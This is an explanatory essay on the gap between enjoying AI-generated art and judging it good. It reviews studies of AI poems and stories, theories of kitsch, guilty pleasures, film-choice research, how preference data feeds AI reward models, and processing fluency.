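# The gap between preference and quality in AI-generated art: why people can like outputs they judge shallow

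## What is the difference between liking a work and judging it good?

When people compare AI-generated poems, stories and pictures with human-made ones, without knowing which is which, they often prefer the AI's. Critics and ordinary users also call AI work generic, hollow or "slop", a word for mass-generated content that looks attractive but has little substance. One person can sincerely have both reactions, because enjoying a work is different from thinking it good, a distinction much older than AI.

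A reader could enjoy a poem and still agree with criticism of its quality. One example is a poem that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Lord Byron, the English Romantic poet. Porter and Machery used it in a 2024 experiment, in which readers liked ChatGPT's poems more than poems by humans. In three four-line stanzas, a proud and beautiful woman walks the earth with "eyes that shine like stars above", hides a broken heart beneath her smile, and leaves the reader with the thought that love can hurt. Most of the rhymes work, and every line is clear on a first reading. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind ChatGPT), reprints the poem. Klinge and colleagues grant that it is coherent in technique and style, but find its imagery "lifeless and generic".

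### Three terms and three gaps

Liking is how much a person enjoys or prefers a work. A quality judgement is their verdict on how good the work is, which may conflict with their enjoyment. That verdict can be wrong because it is a claim about the work, but a person can hardly be wrong about having enjoyed the work, since liking is a fact about them.

For critics, at least, judging a work good is mostly about its artistic value, meaning what it achieves beyond being pleasant, such as originality, insight or a changed view of its subject. Klinge and colleagues contrast this with aesthetic value, roughly a work's beauty, and point out that a work can have plenty of beauty and very little artistic value. In ordinary speech, "good" covers pleasure, beauty and artistic value. One person answering the survey question "How good was this story?" may therefore report how much they enjoyed it, while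 another gives a critical verdict.

Three different findings can pass for proof that people like work that is not good.

The within-person gap exists when someone likes a work they judge poor or shallow. In 2007 Song-Ming Ang started a series of listening parties for "bad songs" that people love, and *Guilty Pleasures Revisited* (2022) takes these parties as its starting point. A guest who adores a song but calls it bad has this gap, and a researcher can detect it only by asking the same guest both whether they like the song and whether they think it is good.

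When one group likes a work that another group, usually trained judges, rates poorly, the disagreement need not be a problem, because each person's enjoyment may match their own verdict. Klinge and colleagues paired ten stories that a jury had picked as winners of a very-short-fiction competition with ten stories by the model GPT-4o, and 67% of readers' choices named the AI story as the more enjoyable. This is only a rough example of such a disagreement, because the jury never saw the AI stories and might have liked them too.

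The label effect is the change in ratings of the same work when people are told that an AI or a human made it. If readers who know nothing about the Byron imitation's origin give it 6 out of 7, and a similar group told that ChatGPT wrote it gives it 4, the label effect is 2 points. The effect can appear in ratings of both enjoyment and quality, so it does not by itself separate the two.

Evidence for one of these gaps is not evidence for the others. Casual readers may love what editors reject without any of them loving something they themselves think is bad. In a blind rating, people aren't told who or what made the work. This removes the label effect, but it doesn't show whether they were rating their own enjoyment or the work's merit.

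### Kulka's conditions for kitsch

Philosophers of art use the word "kitsch" for work that is popular but, in their view, worth little. Painters and art dealers in Munich began using the word around 1870 for cheap artistic goods, and people now apply it to garden gnomes, soap operas and Neuschwanstein Castle. In *Kitsch and Art* (1996), the philosopher Tomáš Kulka set out three conditions that a work must meet to count as kitsch. *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019) quotes these conditions and tests them on pictures of couples kissing.

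Kulka's first condition is that the subject must be "charged with stock emotions" and set off an immediate, unreflective response, as mothers with babies, embracing couples and puppies do. ChatGPT's poem has love, beauty and a broken heart. Klinge and colleagues add that the poem also draws on what the reader already feels about Byron and the other Romantics, much as an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet draws on its owner's memories of Paris.

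Ortlieb and Carbon (2019) want to tighten the first condition so that only positive emotions count, because in their account kitsch avoids death, illness, loss and separation. A heart broken by unrequited love would then seem to disqualify the poem. Ortlieb also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which presents the poem as an example without applying the restriction. One could reconcile the two papers by saying that the sorrow in the poem is decorative, since the woman has lost nobody in particular and the last stanza calls love "the sweetest of all art". But on a strict reading of the 2019 amendment, the poem is a borderline case.

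The second condition is that the audience can recognise the subject "instantly and effortlessly". Ortlieb and Carbon compare a popular picture called *First Kiss*, which shows two round-cheeked, large-headed children in a realistic style, with Picasso's *The Kiss* of 1928, where the lovers look like a heap of perforated stone slabs. Both pictures have the emotional subject, but viewers can recognise it at a glance only in the first. Effortless recognition requires technical competence, so a garbled poem or a toddler's copy of the *Mona Lisa* would fail. It also requires a conventional style, since an unfamiliar one slows the viewer down. ChatGPT's poem easily meets the condition because the reader has met its comparisons many times and the word "doth" marks it as old-fashioned poetry.

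Kulka's third condition is that the work must not substantially enrich our associations with its subject. Magritte's *The Lovers*, also from 1928, shows why Kulka needs this condition. The painting is realistic and its subject is highly emotional, so it meets the first two conditions, but cloth covers the lovers' faces. The viewer has to stop and wonder why, and may come away thinking differently about intimacy or about their own curiosity. Nothing in the ChatGPT poem prompts that kind of thought. Its opening echoes the walking and the beauty in Byron's "She Walks in Beauty" but omits his comparison of the woman to a cloudless night, which is less routine than a comparison to sunlight.

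A reader could identify the features in the first two conditions without judging the work, but the third is itself a judgment that the work has low artistic value. None of the three makes kitsch unpleasant, and the first two partly explain why people enjoy it.

The third condition also depends on who is looking. Ortlieb and Carbon give the example of a child or a foreigner who has never seen a garden gnome. The first gnome adds something to that person's associations, but the tenth does not. Similarly, someone whose first Romantic poem is ChatGPT's imitation may get something from it that a reader of Byron cannot. The two readers can apply the same conditions, reach opposite verdicts and both be right about their own experience. This is one way a gap between groups can arise.

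### Asking one person both questions

Kulka's conditions describe how a work could be both pleasant and poor. The direct test of whether people register pleasantness and quality separately is to ask the same person whether they like a work and whether they think it is good.

In *On kitsch and kič*, Ortlieb, Stojilović and colleagues (2017) showed 36 volunteers photographs of 200 kitsch objects, such as toys, souvenirs and religious ornaments. Twelve volunteers came from each of Bavaria, Serbia and Slovenia, and most were psychology students. They rated each object from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it and, on a separate scale, for how kitschy it was. They also rated how familiar, unambiguous, exciting and threatening it seemed. In all three groups, people liked objects that were exciting and unthreatening. The Bavarians gave higher kitsch ratings to unambiguous objects, while the Serbian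 and Slovenian volunteers gave them to threatening ones. If "kitschy" had simply meant "I dislike it", the same features should have predicted both ratings, in opposite directions, in every group. They did not, at least in Bavaria. However, this was a small pilot study, and the regional difference suggests that the volunteers did not all mean the same thing by "kitschy". A kitsch rating is also at best a stand-in for a quality judgement.

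*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) reports a larger set of double ratings, collected to place films on a scale from pure entertainment to pure self-improvement. Each of 145 American volunteers scored 60 films twice, once as a "want" film, valuable mainly in the short term, and once as a "should" film, valuable mainly in the long term. Across the 500 films that the researchers went on to use, the correlation between the average "want" and "should" scores was −0.22. That is weak, since −1 means perfect opposition and 0 means no relation, and "want" scores account for only about 5% of the variation in "should" scores.

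So the raters did not just give each film one overall mark, which would have produced a strong positive correlation. But part of the separation came from the instructions. The researchers had defined the two terms for the volunteers beforehand, and they treated the negative correlation as a sign that the volunteers had understood. They also paid a bonus to the raters whose scores came closest to everyone else's, which rewards guessing the common opinion over reporting one's own, though five research assistants who worked for a flat fee produced similar scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets. Long-term value is also broader than artistic value, since even a dull documentary about pensions might have a good deal of it.

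### Guilty pleasures

The everyday term "guilty pleasure" seems to name the gap between how much a person likes a work and how good they think it is. A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys while feeling bad about enjoying it, and the obvious explanation is that they think the work is bad and believe people shouldn't enjoy bad work.

In *An empirical investigation of guilty pleasures*, Goffin and Cova (2019) report three studies of why people feel guilty about some of the things they enjoy. They tentatively concluded that the guilt has more to do with personal norms and other people's expectations than with aesthetic norms, standards by which some responses to a work are more fitting than others. They already had a reason to doubt that aesthetic norms explained the guilt, because survey evidence suggested that most people do not believe in them. In a study by Cova and an international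 team, with more than 2,000 respondents in 19 countries, most did not treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for anyone else. However, most people do distinguish good taste from bad, as Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz observe.

If they are right, guilt is a poor sign of a gap between what a person likes and what they judge good. A student may feel guilty about reading a thriller she considers excellent because she had meant to spend the evening revising. A guest at one of Ang's parties may love a song, think it terrible and feel no guilt.

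Togans and McConnell (2025) have since measured the emotions involved. In the first of their three studies, 146 American undergraduates thought about either a guilty pleasure or their previous morning, then rated separately how positive and how negative their thoughts were, each from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated an ambivalence score by taking the average of the two ratings and subtracting the difference between them, so the score is high only when both feelings are strong. For example, ratings of 8 and 7 give a score of 6.5, while 8 and 1 give −2.5. Students thinking about guilty pleasures scored higher than those thinking about their morning. Across the three studies, people reported amusement, contentment and enthusiasm together with guilt, embarrassment and shame, and they were less willing to share their guilty pleasures with strangers, acquaintances or grandparents than with friends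 and immediate family.

The scoring method is a good model for research on AI art because it records both reactions separately, whereas a single scale would average them. The results are weaker as evidence about artistic quality. The definition that the students read counted food among works of art, and food and audiovisual media together made up more than half of the pleasures people named. Someone who feels bad about eating sweets is not judging how original the sweets are. The reluctance to tell grandparents also fits Goffin and Cova's point about social expectations better than it fits a private judgement that the work is poor.

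Conversely, a person may accept that a work is good and get nothing from it. Phillips reports in *Guilty Pleasures* that Johannes Franzen asked people on the social network Bluesky about their "guilty displeasures", the books, films or music that they feel they should like but cannot.

### Films for tonight and films for next week

Choices can reveal a conflict that people never put into words. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) let people choose from real highbrow and lowbrow films. Some participants chose one film at a time, to watch soon. Others chose several at once, including some to watch later. As the researchers predicted, people who chose ahead picked more highbrow films.

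*Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010), a set of lecture slides by a Harvard economist, gives figures for people choosing from a list of 24 films, which included lowbrow ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List*. When picking a film for the same night, 66% of people chose a lowbrow one, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

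Laibson explains this without assuming a conflict between the films people like and the films they respect. Suppose that *Four Weddings* gives 7 units of benefit while the viewer watches it, and *Schindler's List* gives 4 units during the viewing and another 4 later, perhaps as something to think about. Suppose also that people count any benefit that is not immediate at half its value.

| | *Four Weddings and a Funeral* | *Schindler's List* |
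|---|---|---|
| Choosing for tonight | 7 | 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 |
| Choosing for next week | ½ × 7 = 3.5 | ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 |

The viewer chooses the comedy for tonight and the drama for next week, although their opinion of each film never changes. In this model, the person who puts off *Schindler's List* still expects some immediate benefit from watching it tonight, but less than from the comedy.

Researchers in this field call the two kinds of film "vices" and "virtues", by analogy with chocolate and fruit. In an email published in Farrell's (2004) post *More on Netflix* on the blog Crooked Timber, Hunt Stilwell objected that the analogy is strained. He argued that chocolate has a downside that comes later, whereas *The Mask* takes two hours to watch, the same as a serious film.

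Milkman and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory, using rental records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its subscribers. Customers listed the films they wanted in advance and could keep up to three discs at home for as long as they liked, with no late fees. They therefore chose films ahead of time but decided when to watch them once the discs were at home. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006. The researchers scored each film by its "should" rating minus its "want" rating, and estimated these scores for the full catalogue from features such as genre and age.

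Customers kept the more demanding films longer, but not by much. On average, a customer kept a film 2% longer than another whose score was one standard deviation lower. Near the extremes of the score, the researchers estimated that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, 17% (about a day and a half) longer than the science-fiction thriller *Alien vs. Predator*. They also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more demanding of the two, compared with 11.3% when it was the less demanding.

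These figures measure delay. Quickflix recorded when discs went out and came back, but no customer told the researchers how much they had enjoyed a film. A subscriber could put off *Kokoda Frontline* for two weeks and then like it better than anything else that month. The researchers did ask 121 other people who had rented DVDs why they had returned such a pair out of order. Of these, 64.5% answered that the "want" film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4% were saving the "should" film for the right mood. Only 4.1% had held on to the "should" film because they liked it so much more. None of these answers amounts to thinking the "want" film worse.

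Among the more experienced Quickflix customers, the delay was smaller, and they kept renting demanding films, so they evidently still wanted to see them. The film studies show that the same population answers "Which would you rather watch now?" and "Which would you like to have lined up?" differently, and neither question is about which film is better.

### How preferences enter the training of AI models

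The choice of question matters for AI because developers use people's choices to build the models. A generative model is a program trained on a very large number of examples to produce new text, images or sound. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people have written. This makes the model fluent, and also more likely to produce common continuations. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it will write a poem in the style of Byron when asked.

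Most developers add a stage that relies on human preferences. In a blind pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs without being told who or what made either, and picks one. Developers use the records of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any new output a score that predicts how much people will prefer it. Developers then adjust the generative model so that its outputs get higher scores.

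Suppose a rater compares a poem by Byron with ChatGPT's imitation and picks the imitation. She may have thought it was better written, or she may have enjoyed it more while considering Byron's the finer poem. The record would be the same in both cases, because it contains only the two poems and her choice. A reward model trained on thousands of such records can learn to predict what people choose, but it gets no direct information about whether they chose for pleasure or for merit.

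## Do people enjoy AI-made work that they also judge shallow?

In recent tests with poems and short stories, general readers mostly enjoyed the AI's work more than the human work. They also tended to rate its quality higher, which suggests they didn't find it hollow. Klinge and colleagues came closest to testing whether the same person can enjoy a work and judge it shallow, because they asked each reader which of two stories they enjoyed more and which was kitschier. Many of those readers enjoyed stories they considered sentimental or undemanding, but rarely ones they considered bad.

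### Poems and stories that readers preferred

The imitation of Byron is one of fifty poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote for Porter and Machery's 2024 experiments. The poems imitate ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery used the first poems the program produced, without picking the best, and compared them with real poems by the same ten poets. In one experiment, 696 people with no special expertise in poetry rated poems on 14 qualities. On average, they rated ChatGPT's poems higher for overall quality and for particular qualities such as rhythm and beauty. By contrast, in several earlier experiments that Porter and Machery review, readers rated computer-written poems below human ones.

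A rating of overall quality is meant to measure quality. If these readers used it that way, they enjoyed the poems and also thought they were good. A critic who finds the Byron imitation lifeless disagrees with them about its merit, so the gap is between groups of people. The comparison also disadvantaged some of the human poets. Chaucer wrote in Middle English, and few casual readers can follow T. S. Eliot's allusions without notes, whereas ChatGPT's versions are easy to understand on a first reading.

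Fiction took a little longer to reach this point. In October 2024, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* described ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as those by human authors. By August 2026, the AI stories were ahead in *Bot or not*, a widely reported experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Marketplace based an American radio episode, *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2 December 2026), on the same research.

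In the main part of their study, Sears and Weisberg recruited 1,682 adults and used six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Each person read one story and rated its quality and how engaging and absorbing it was, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, as Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports.

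Engagement and quality both went up, by similar amounts. If readers had been enjoying stories they thought were shallow, engagement should have gone up while quality stayed level or fell. Weisberg has pointed out that the AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. A creative writing teacher would probably mark the AI versions down for this, but the readers either did not notice it or did not think it a fault.

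The researchers labelled each story as the work of either a human or ChatGPT, and some of the labels were false. Because they gave both labels to both kinds of story, the labels cannot explain why the AI stories did better. The AI stories gained a further 3% when readers believed that a person had written them. The best-rated combination was an AI story with a human label, according to a statement by the publisher quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

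The study's weak point is that it used only six stories. About 280 people read each one, so the study measures precisely how people rate these six, but much less precisely how they rate AI and human fiction in general. If one of the three human stories happened to be dull or confusing, that alone could account for a good part of a 6% difference. The results follow the same pattern in an earlier draft of the paper, which counted 1,498 readers, but adding readers doesn't make up for having so few stories.

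An informal test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence suggests that AI doesn't win only because the human writers are weak. In August 2025 he posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked visitors to rate each one and guess whether a human or an AI had written it. The visitors preferred the AI stories, as PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported. The human contributors were Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them, according to Lawrence (2025). However, they write long novels, and 350 words is an odd length for them. The voters were volunteers who followed a novelist's blog, and Lawrence thinks that people like that don't much care for short stories. When he ran a similar test two years earlier, six of the eight entries scored three stars or less.

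### Pictures and the forced choice

The results for pictures are less favourable to AI. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 250 people rated works on a scale. In the other, 102 people had to choose between two works. Those who had to choose preferred human art, both in what they liked and in what they valued, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference.

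The researchers suggest that rating scales may be too coarse to detect small preferences. A gallery visitor who gives almost every pleasant landscape a 5 out of 7 might give both a human picture and an AI picture a 5, but choose the human one every time if she had to take one home. One person's 5 can also be another person's 3, which adds noise when different people rate different pictures. In a forced choice, each person judges both works by the same standard.

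It is unclear from Jacobs and colleagues' abstract whether participants knew which pictures were AI-made. If the pictures were labelled, the preference could be a response to the labels, and showing a "human" picture next to an "AI" one might well strengthen that effect. If they were not labelled, people were responding to something in the pictures themselves, and only then would the finding count against the idea that people enjoy AI work more when they don't know AI made it.

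A forced choice does not always favour human work. Klinge and colleagues also made people choose between two unlabelled works, and people chose the AI's stories more often. The two studies' results may differ because of the medium, the particular works or the labelling, but the forced choice alone cannot explain the difference.

### How GPT-4o rewrote ten prize-winning stories

The prize-winning stories in the kitsch experiment were about 500 words each and came from the Flash 500 competition. Klinge and colleagues ranked the winning stories by how kitschy they seemed, then selected ten at random while keeping some variety.

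To produce the AI counterparts, the researchers first gave GPT-4o a human story and asked it to summarize the theme in fewer than 20 words, leaving out the style and the characters' names. Then they gave GPT-4o only that summary and asked for a new story of about the same length as the original, up to 450 words. The new story therefore shared the original's theme without paraphrasing it.

In one of the originals, by Kelly Railton, a man called Tom sits on a park bench for hours and drinks from a bottle in his jacket whenever nobody is passing. He remembers being drunk in a children's playground and screaming the name Bella while the other parents hurried their children away. He still doesn't know where she is. GPT-4o summarised this as a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss" caused by negligence and substance abuse. In its new story, a man called Sam is in a dark room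 with a whiskey bottle in one hand and a toy lion in the other. His five-year-old daughter had begged him to play outside, but he was too drugged to get up, and a driver hit her and fled. At the end, Sam feels "a flicker of resolve" and thinks he might honour her memory by changing.

In Railton's story, the reader has to work out what happened in the playground, and Tom gets no comfort. In GPT-4o's story, the reader learns exactly what happened, how Sam feels about it and that there may be hope for him. Someone could find GPT-4o's story more moving on a quick reading, and someone could also call it manipulative.

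The method may have added to the sentimentality. GPT-4o chose the word "heartbreaking", which became part of the instructions in the second step. A human writer asked to write 450 words about heartbreaking guilt and tragic loss might also have used the toy lion. No human writers worked from the same summaries, so the experiment cannot separate the model's habits from the effect of the summary. The instructions also did not ask for subtlety or an unusual style, so the stories show what GPT-4o wrote by default.

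### Four meanings of "kitsch"

In a pilot study, Klinge and colleagues showed 60 people pairs of stories side by side, without saying who or what had written them. Each person read five pairs, could return for the other five, and picked the kitschier story in each. The AI story got 50.7% of the 485 votes, which looks like no difference.

However, the researchers had also asked participants to define "kitsch" in their own words, and the definitions varied widely. Two groups' votes had cancelled each other out. The twenty people who thought kitsch was sentimental or emotionally manipulative named the AI story as kitschier in 68.2% of their votes, while the nineteen who thought it was simply bad art did so in only 31.0%.

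For the main study, the researchers turned the answers into four written definitions and asked each of 101 new participants to pick one before they started reading:

- **Emotionally charged.** The story uses familiar feelings such as love and grief, and may seem to press the reader's buttons.
- **Easy to read.** The story follows standard patterns, and the reader does not need to look for a deeper meaning or rethink anything. The researchers call this definition "hedonic fluency", a term from the psychology of why people like what they can take in easily.
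- **Bad art.** The story is of low quality, perhaps because it is boring, clumsy or in poor taste.
- **Niche taste.** The story is corny, quirky or over the top in a way that some people enjoy, often ironically.

Each participant then read five pairs of stories. For each pair, they chose the story that was kitschier by their own definition. Next, the researchers asked them to disregard kitsch and choose the story they had enjoyed more.

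This time, participants judged the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of the 505 comparisons. That figure depends heavily on how many people picked each definition of kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged chose the AI story 85.1% of the time, against 31.8% for those who defined it as bad art. The researchers conclude that readers recognise AI stories as kitsch if they understand the word as philosophers of art do, which the researchers take to mean the emotional and easy-reading definitions. But only 52 of the 101 participants picked one of those definitions. The other 49 usually judged the prize-winning human story kitschier.

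The definitions affected enjoyment much less. The AI stories' share was 67% overall and ranged from roughly 60% to 72% across groups.

### Kitschier and more enjoyable

Those two overall figures do not show that the same people gave both answers about the same story. One set of readers could have found the AI stories kitschy while a different set enjoyed them. Klinge and colleagues therefore estimated how often people in each group enjoyed the AI story more when they had judged it the kitschier of the two, and how often they did so when they had judged the human story kitschier. Multiplying the first estimate by the share of comparisons in which the AI story was judged kitschier gives the share in which it was both kitschier and more enjoyable.

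| Meaning of "kitsch" | People | AI story kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, if judged kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, if human story judged kitschier | AI story both kitschier and enjoyed more (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 54% |
| Easy to read | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% | 56% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% | 9% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% | 30% |

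For the people who defined kitsch as easy reading, the calculation is 0.706 × 0.80, or about 56%. This is approximate because the 80% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between story pairs. The approximation seems good, since calculating total enjoyment across all four groups in the same way gives 67%, which matches the observed figure.

In more than half of their comparisons, people who defined kitsch as sentimental or easy reading both judged the AI story kitschier and enjoyed it more. This is the study's best evidence that readers can see the qualities critics complain about and still like the story.

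The evidence is weaker that people like AI stories *because* they are kitschy, which the researchers offer as one interpretation. They point to the easy-reading group, whose chance of enjoying the AI story more was 80% when they judged it kitschier and 52% when they did not. The 52% is based on about 25 comparisons by at most 17 people. The group both enjoyed the AI story more and judged it kitschier in 56% of comparisons, but this adds little support. They chose the AI story so often on both questions that the figure would be about 51% even if the two answers were unrelated.

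The wording of the definition also connects the two answers. The full text that participants saw described easy-reading kitsch as "skillfully written and pleasant to read". Anyone who followed that definition and picked the AI story as kitschier had already called it pleasant, so their enjoyment is hardly surprising. The emotional definition is more mixed, since it mentions manipulation but also describes the delight of feeling familiar emotions as part of the fun.

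For the same reason, neither answer shows that a reader thought the story was poor. People who chose the easy-reading definition and applied it to the AI story were agreeing that it had no deeper layer they needed to work out. They did not have to say whether that was a fault. One could call such a story shallow, but readers can admire a good joke or a well-made detective story that is shallow in the same sense.

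The bad-art group did have to make that kind of judgement, and they mostly enjoyed the story they thought was better written. They enjoyed the AI story more than the human story only 28.6% of the time when they judged the AI story to be worse, compared with 90.7% when they judged the human story to be worse. The study therefore does not show that people typically like AI stories they themselves call bad.

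In about 15% of this group's comparisons, people enjoyed the story they had just marked as worse. They still preferred 28.6% of the AI stories they had marked down, compared with 9.3% of the human ones. That might be a small sign of a within-person gap particular to AI writing, but these percentages represent only about ten comparisons for the AI stories and seven for the human ones. The definition could have hidden more cases, because it gave "not fun to read" as an example of bad quality. A participant who thought a story was poor but great fun might not have known how to rate it.

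The 22 people in the bad-art row were in effect judging quality blind, and in 68% of comparisons they rated the jury's prize-winning story as the worse one. That fits the quality ratings in the poetry and Villanova studies. General readers who prefer the AI's work usually think it is better, and they disagree with the experts about that.

### A single model and five minutes per pair

All ten AI stories came from one version of GPT-4o, dated August 2024, although the paper appeared in April 2026. Klinge and colleagues argue that it was among the best models when they prepared the stories and that their findings should hold for language models in general. The experiment can't establish that. Developers have since released much more capable models, which might write less sentimental stories, or equally sentimental ones that are even more enjoyable. This limitation applies even more to Porter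 and Machery's poems, which came from an even older version of ChatGPT. These studies document how people responded to particular models working from simple instructions.

The choice of human stories matters as much as the choice of model, because participants only rated each story against the other one in its pair. The researchers deliberately included some human stories that they considered kitschy. GPT-4o would probably have seemed kitschier against a more austere set, and it might have seemed restrained against ten stories from a romance magazine. A competition win also doesn't guarantee that a story suits a general reader. Juries read hundreds of entries and may reward stories that differ from the rest, while a participant who reads five pairs for a small payment doesn't have that basis for comparison.

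Participants also spent little time on each story. On average, they took 22 minutes and 14 seconds to read ten stories and answer all the questions. Reading every word would have required a pace of more than 210 words a minute, which is normal for a single reading but leaves no time to reread anything. The instructions also invited people to vote before they had finished if they had already made up their minds. These conditions favour stories whose meaning is clear within the first few paragraphs. Railton's story about Tom might gain from a second reading, once the reader knows what the playground scene is about, but few participants can have read it twice.

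The researchers kept the stories short to avoid tiring people, and they expect that clear results would be harder to get with longer ones. But Lawrence believes that if enough people read eight novellas of 20,000 words each, the human authors would win outright. He has no data for this, and the models have improved since he wrote it in 2025. But a longer story tests things that a 500-word one does not, such as whether the plot holds together and whether the characters remain interesting after the first strong emotion.

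Short tests also give people little chance to find AI writing generic, because they would have to see the same features across many works. The Villanova participants each read one story. Those who read a ChatGPT story could not have known whether it stated its theme explicitly because that suited the story or because ChatGPT does so in nearly every story. In the kitsch experiment, people read only five AI stories, mixed in with five human ones. Someone who read fifty AI stories might enjoy the first few as much as these participants did, but be tired of the repeated dying children and flickers of resolve by the end.

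## Why is easy and familiar work pleasant?

Part of the pleasure of an easy poem or picture may come from the ease itself. People tend to like what they can recognise and understand easily, and this ease is called processing fluency. A reader of ChatGPT's imitation of Byron understands "eyes that shine like stars above" at once, and the ease gives her a slight good feeling. Because she feels it while reading, she takes it as her response to the poem.

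In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose a theory of beauty in which the more fluently someone can process an object, the more they will like it. In their account, symmetry, sharp contrast and familiar shapes all please people because they make an object easier to take in.

Perceptual fluency is how easily people can make out what is physically there, so a sharp photograph has more of it than a blurred one. Conceptual fluency is how easily they can grasp what something means and relate it to what they already know. It depends on factors such as a message's complexity and coherence (Schwarz, 2020). A contract in large, clear type is easy to see but hard to understand. When researchers compare AI stories with human ones, the print is usually the same, so any difference in ease is mostly conceptual.

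### Circles, smiles and background music

The basic experiments use simple images because researchers can make them easier or harder to see without changing what they show. *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports three such experiments, with 109 participants in total. In one, people judged shapes prettier and less ugly the more the shapes stood out from the background.

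People seem to like strong contrast because it makes seeing easier, rather than for its own sake. Reber and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people circles for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Contrast affected the ratings when people had only a brief look, but not at 10 seconds, when they had plenty of time to make out even a faint circle. If contrast were attractive in itself, it should still have affected the ratings after the longer look.

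In *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) looked for physical signs of the good feeling. They attached electrodes over the cheek muscle used for smiling and the brow muscle used for frowning, then showed 16 students slightly obscured drawings of things like horses and houses. Just before each drawing, an outline flashed for about 16 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice. A matching outline made the drawing easier to recognise.

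Half of the students rated how positive their reaction was on a four-point scale. They gave the easier drawings an average of 2.46 and the harder ones 2.19, and their smiling muscles were more active just after the easier ones. The other half rated their negative reactions, and neither their ratings nor their muscle activity differed between the easier and harder drawings. In a second study, 22 students saw drawings for between 300 and 900 milliseconds. The longer they saw a drawing, the more they liked it and the more active their smiling muscles were. The groups were small and the reactions mild, but the muscle readings suggest that ease is slightly pleasant even before people are asked for their opinion.

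Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested the last step, in which people credit the feeling to the work. They showed people a word before each picture. People liked the picture most when the word named it ("dog" before a dog), less when the word was only related ("key" before a lock) and least when it was unrelated ("snow" before a desk). The researchers then repeated the experiment with strange background music. They told some participants that the music might influence their feelings, and these participants no longer liked the easier pictures more. They told others that it might influence how readily things came to mind, and these participants still preferred the easier pictures. People apparently relied on the pleasant feeling until they had another explanation for it.

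### Typical patterns and predictable sentences

Familiarity makes an object easier to process even when a person has never seen that particular object before. In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) created two random patterns of eight dots and moved the dots to make many distorted versions of each. In the first experiment, 68 students studied 80 of these versions, called "Acks" and "Blubs". They then rated the attractiveness of 120 new versions, and finally sorted them into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could.

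Participants found a pattern more attractive, and sorted it faster, the closer it was to the original, which they had never seen. The correlation between distortion and attractiveness was −0.37, and it shrank to −0.20 when the researchers controlled for sorting speed. In a second experiment, with 66 students and patterns based on a square and a diamond, the same control shrank the correlation from −0.80 to −0.62. Ease therefore accounts for part of the appeal of typical examples, but in the second experiment most of the link remained. Sorting speed may be an imperfect measure of ease, or people may also like typical things for other reasons.

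Two experiments with words are closer to literature. Whittlesea found that people judged the last word of a sentence more pleasant when the sentence had led them to expect it ("stormy seas tossed the boat") than when it surprised them ("stormy seas tossed the lamp"). Winkielman and Cacioppo point out that the raters may have been reacting to the whole sentence. In the other experiment, Topolinski and colleagues gave people sets of three words. Some sets had a hidden link, as "salt", "deep" and "foam" all suggest the sea, and others had none. People's frowning muscles were more active after the unlinked sets, although the participants had not noticed that any of the words were linked.

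A language model learns by predicting the next word in human writing, so it tends to choose the word readers expect. Expected words are easy to read, which could make its prose pleasant, and raters who prefer such prose may pass a typicality bias on to the next model. But a story is much more than a series of expected words, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence concerns mild reactions to things like vases, simple melodies and abstract shapes.

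### Repetition

People also tend to like something more after seeing or hearing it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about it. Robert Zajonc described this "mere exposure effect" in 1968, and others have since found it with faces, words and melodies. The fluency explanation is that each encounter makes the next one easier to process.

Familiarity does not always increase liking. Van den Bergh and Vrana found that liking rose over the first nine exposures. By the 27th, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice, but fallen if it was obvious. Dechêne and colleagues showed people 40 Japanese characters too briefly for them to see consciously, then asked them to rate the characters' attractiveness. Familiarity raised the ratings only when people judged the old characters alongside new ones.

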